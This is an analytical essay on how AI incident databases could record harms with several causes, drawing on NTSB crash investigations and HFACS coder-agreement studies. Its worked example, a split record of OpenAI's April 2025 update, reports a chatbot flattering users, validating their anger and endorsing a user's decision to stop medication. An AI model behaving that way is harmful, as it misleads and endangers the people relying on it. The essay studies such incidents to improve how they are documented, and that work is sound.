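The simplest change is to let coders choose several labels in each field. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean rail accidents, similarly codes each of eight causes as present or absent, so one accident can have several. Coders could then label HH both "Human" and "AI" for entity, and both "Intentional" and "Unintentional" for intent. This would distinguish it from incidents about which nothing is known, but a reader couldn't tell which intent belonged to which entity. The same four labels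 would also fit a fraudster whose chatbot accidentally invented a detail.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that models could score the relevance of every category, such as each of its seven risk domains, instead of choosing one. This works for domains, because a harm can concern both misinformation and dependence on a chatbot. It works less well for intent, because a score of 0.5 for "Intentional" could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, or that the company intended the return visits but not the harm. The MIT team also notes that language models' ratings can cluster in a narrow band of a scale, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 may mean very little.

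A third option is to split intent into separate fields for the product choice, the goal it served, the model's tendency, and what the company knew and when. Researchers could then find joint-cause harms by searching for entries that record both a deliberate choice and an unspecified tendency. A detailed schema can still omit these fields. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose 30 fields. These include one for causes, which they found missing from the basic fields of two existing databases, but none for intent or knowledge.

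Editors could also mark how well established each entry is. The AI Incident Database describes every developer, deployer and harmed party as "alleged", which is prudent, but the word covers both untested accusations and facts that a company has confirmed. Editors could separate these by marking entries as alleged, reported (for what journalists learn from employees), admitted or found by a court. They should also distinguish admissions, such as OpenAI's that it launched HH despite its testers' doubts, from accounts in which a company concedes nothing, such as OpenAI's statement that the flattery was unintended.

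Split fields and evidence marks work best together, because the evidence is often much better for one part of a joint-cause harm than for another.

### How crash investigators list several causes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, names a probable cause and any contributing factors for each crash. In 2018 a Tesla in Mountain View, California, hit the end of a concrete barrier while its Autopilot system was steering, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives a probable cause with two parts: Autopilot steered out of the lane because of its limitations, and the driver failed to react, probably because of a phone game and too much reliance on the system. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention as a contributing factor.

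The Tesla crash is close to a joint-cause harm, since nobody wanted the car to steer towards a barrier but Tesla had chosen how to monitor drivers. The NTSB separately listed a damaged crash cushion that made the driver's injuries worse. A chatbot record could likewise list the causes of an injury separately from factors that made it worse, which may include a missing crisis alert.

Ranking the causes is harder to defend. Also in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in. Yet the NTSB named only the operator, who was looking at her phone, in its probable cause. It attributed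 several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Visual Expert, a site about human factors, called these conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB had accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automated vehicles.

Ranking causes may not matter much for prevention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers a crash in Philadelphia in which a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Ford driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol, probable phone use and overreliance on the automation. It listed Ford's design, which permitted the excessive speed, last among the contributing factors. But it addressed its recommendations to Ford and federal agencies, and none to drivers. An incident database could list a company's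 choices and a model's tendency without deciding which was the main cause.

### What finer coding costs

Safety researchers have measured how agreement between analysts changes when a coding scheme requires more detail. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which began in aviation, sorts the causes of an accident into 19 categories across four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Analysts start with the act and work upwards, so they can record a pilot's mistake alongside a manager's failure to deal with a known problem.

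In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 trained coders classify 95 causes from real accident reports. In *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested a different scheme by having 11 people who work in outdoor activities each code the same causes twice.

| Study | Agreement with fewer codes | Agreement with more codes |
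|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 84.8% with 4 levels | 68.7% with 19 categories |
| Goode and colleagues | 68.8% and 73.9% with 14 codes | 58.5% and 64.1% with 107 codes |

More detail lowered agreement in both studies, but some categories lost more than others. Ergai measured agreement on each category using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works for any number of coders. Alpha was 0.82 for "failed to correct a known problem" and only 0.46 for "decision error". This is encouraging for a database field that records what a company knew, because the category closest to it was among the easiest to code consistently.

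However, Ergai's coders received each cause as a ready-made statement, whereas coders of AI incidents have to find the causes in several reports. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) gave 123 naval aviators a more realistic task. They read an account of one of two accidents and chose from 147 detailed codes that the US Department of Defense had added to a version of HFACS. Two of these codes concerned failing to correct a known problem. For one of the accidents, an average of 72 percent of the aviators agreed on whether each of these two codes applied. The lowest possible figure is 50 percent, because a code either applies or doesn't.

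Accuracy was also poor. Two experts thought that 21 codes applied to one accident and 26 to the other. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes and nine of the 26. They agreed much better about codes that did not apply.

That pattern can make an overall score misleading. Suppose two coders each choose five of the 147 codes and have only two in common. They agree about 141 codes, or 96 percent, although they share only two of the eight codes that either chose. Burnham (2017), who worked at the Air Force Safety Center, made a similar objection to a favourable review of HFACS. He also reported that the US Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version was unreliable. Scott Shappell, who helped create HFACS, replied that the 147 added codes had caused the problem, and called it imprudent to abandon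 the framework instead of reducing the number of codes.

Shappell's reply is reasonable, but it also supports keeping a new scheme small. A record for joint-cause harms needs perhaps ten fields rather than 147, each with a short list of permitted answers.

### The April 2025 update as a split record

The record below is an illustration, not an entry from any database. It relies on the accounts from OpenAI and The New York Times and on Fortune's report on the system prompt.

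| Field | Entry | Evidence | What internal records could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in training | Added a reward signal from users' ratings, along with changes to memory and data | Admitted | The weight of each signal |
| Choice to release | Launched HH although some expert testers said it felt slightly off | Admitted | Who approved the launch and what they had read |
| Goal | A more "intuitive and effective" personality; more daily return visits | Company's account; reported | Plans written before the launch |
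| Model tendency | Flattered users and validated their doubts and anger | Admitted | How often each version did this |
| Instructions | Model Spec forbade sycophancy; system prompt said to match the user's "vibe" | Published; reported | Other instructions used in training |
| Link between choice and tendency | Several changes may have combined to weaken the main reward signal | Company's account | Tests of the model with and without the rating signal |
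| Knowledge before launch | Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to validate users | Reported | Dated messages, and whether senior managers saw them |
| Knowledge after launch | By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was falling short | Admitted | When anyone senior recognised a danger to users' health |
| Harm | ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop medication; nobody has publicly tied an injury to HH | Reported | Complaints and full transcripts |
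| Response | Changed the system prompt on 27 April and began the rollback on 28 April | Admitted | Why OpenAI chose to go back to GG |

No court has made a finding on any of these entries. Florida's allegation that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users would go in the "Goal" field, marked "alleged", without replacing what is already there.

Editors can fill in the fields for the company's choices, the tendency and the response fairly well from public evidence, but the evidence is much weaker for the goal, the link and the company's knowledge. OpenAI explained the link on 29 April by writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and three days later it described several changes that may have combined. These explanations are compatible, but an editor who copied only the earlier one would make the cause look simpler than OpenAI later thought it was.

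An entry about knowledge should state who knew what and when, and describe the conditions of any test. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and did not explicitly ask them to look for sycophancy. The testers' vague warning is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the danger, but it is also little evidence that the test was adequate.

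Readers who want a single code can still work one out from the record, using whichever definition of intent they prefer. They could see which facts they relied on, and a later editor could update one field without judging the whole incident again.

HH is unusually easy to code because OpenAI published a long explanation and dozens of current and former employees spoke to reporters. For the companion apps that discouraged users from leaving, a coder could describe the tendency in detail but would have to enter "unknown" for most of what the companies intended and knew.

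### Disagreement, labour and missing evidence

Coders can disagree on any of the ten fields. If two coders agree on each field 85 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent, of the time. However, few researchers need the whole record to match. Someone studying product choices can use the product choice field even if coders disagree about the goal. A single intent code produces fewer disagreements partly because coders make fewer judgments, but readers can't tell from it whether two coders disagreed about the facts or only about which outcome to classify.

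Labour is a more serious problem. Paeth and colleagues reported that when the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied CSET's harm taxonomy to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to 188. If two people each spent two hours coding a split record for every incident, 988 incidents would take nearly 4,000 hours. Editors could save most of that time by keeping split records only for suspected joint-cause harms, but they would then miss cases where the first reports mentioned only one cause. A language model could draft the entries, but people would still need to check the entries about knowledge, where a small error could amount to a false accusation.

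Database editors work mainly from public reports and lack an investigator's access. Ford was a formal party to the NTSB's investigation, and its staff helped test the car's driver-monitoring camera. Even with this help, the NTSB found important gaps, because no federal rule requires cars to record how their partial automation was working before a crash. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents, for example because nobody kept adequate logs.

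Every field needs an "unknown" option that is separate from "no". The Korean rail study marked a cause as absent unless the investigation report explicitly identified it. That is reasonable when professional investigators have looked for each cause, but a newspaper may leave out a company's internal warnings because its reporters never saw them.

### Could a fuller record do harm?

A database that appears to assign blame might prejudice a trial. The NTSB avoids some of this risk because it does not assign fault and the U.S. Code bars its reports from lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover. That law does not cover a private database of AI incidents. An entry compiled from public sources would rarely give lawyers anything they could not find themselves, but potential jurors might read it, and "conscious disregard: yes" looks like a verdict. Editors can reduce the danger by recording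 dated facts and leaving out such legal labels unless a court has made a finding, in which case they should also note whether it is under appeal.

A fuller record could also give companies another reason to disclose little. Half of the ten entries for HH are based on OpenAI's admissions, so a company's lawyers may advise it to publish a shorter post after its next incident. A field for the company's response helps a little, because editors can use it to credit a quick rollback. Editors would help more by also entering "company has not explained" for companies that publish nothing.

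### What a validation study would have to measure

Researchers should test a split record before it comes into wide use and report agreement separately for each field. They should also report agreement on only the entries that at least one coder filled in, because shared blanks can inflate the score. The coders should have had no part in designing the form, and they should also code the same incidents with the existing intent code for comparison.

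The difference between Ergai's results and O'Connor's suggests testing coders on two tasks. One group would classify passages that already state the relevant facts, while the other would start from the full set of reports. If only coders in the second group disagree with one another, editors need better ways to find evidence. If coders disagree within both groups, the definitions are probably at fault.

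Agreement between coders would not show that their records are right. *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care*, a French study, reported a kappa of 0.685 between the investigators but only 0.028 between the investigators and an expert, which is barely better than chance. Researchers could check each field of a split record against documents from lawsuits, although litigated cases are unlikely to be typical.

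The study should also measure how long each record takes to complete and whether it helps readers. Researchers could give one group the split records and another the existing codes, then ask both groups what the company chose, what it knew before the injury, and which claims remain unproven. If the groups answered equally well, the extra fields would not be worth the work.

Finally, the sample would have to be much larger than the ten incidents in MIT's June 2026 pilot. If the true rate of agreement on a field is about 70 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 81 incidents (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1²). Mengesha and colleagues counted only 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm, so researchers would have to combine several years of incidents or include other kinds of joint-cause harm.
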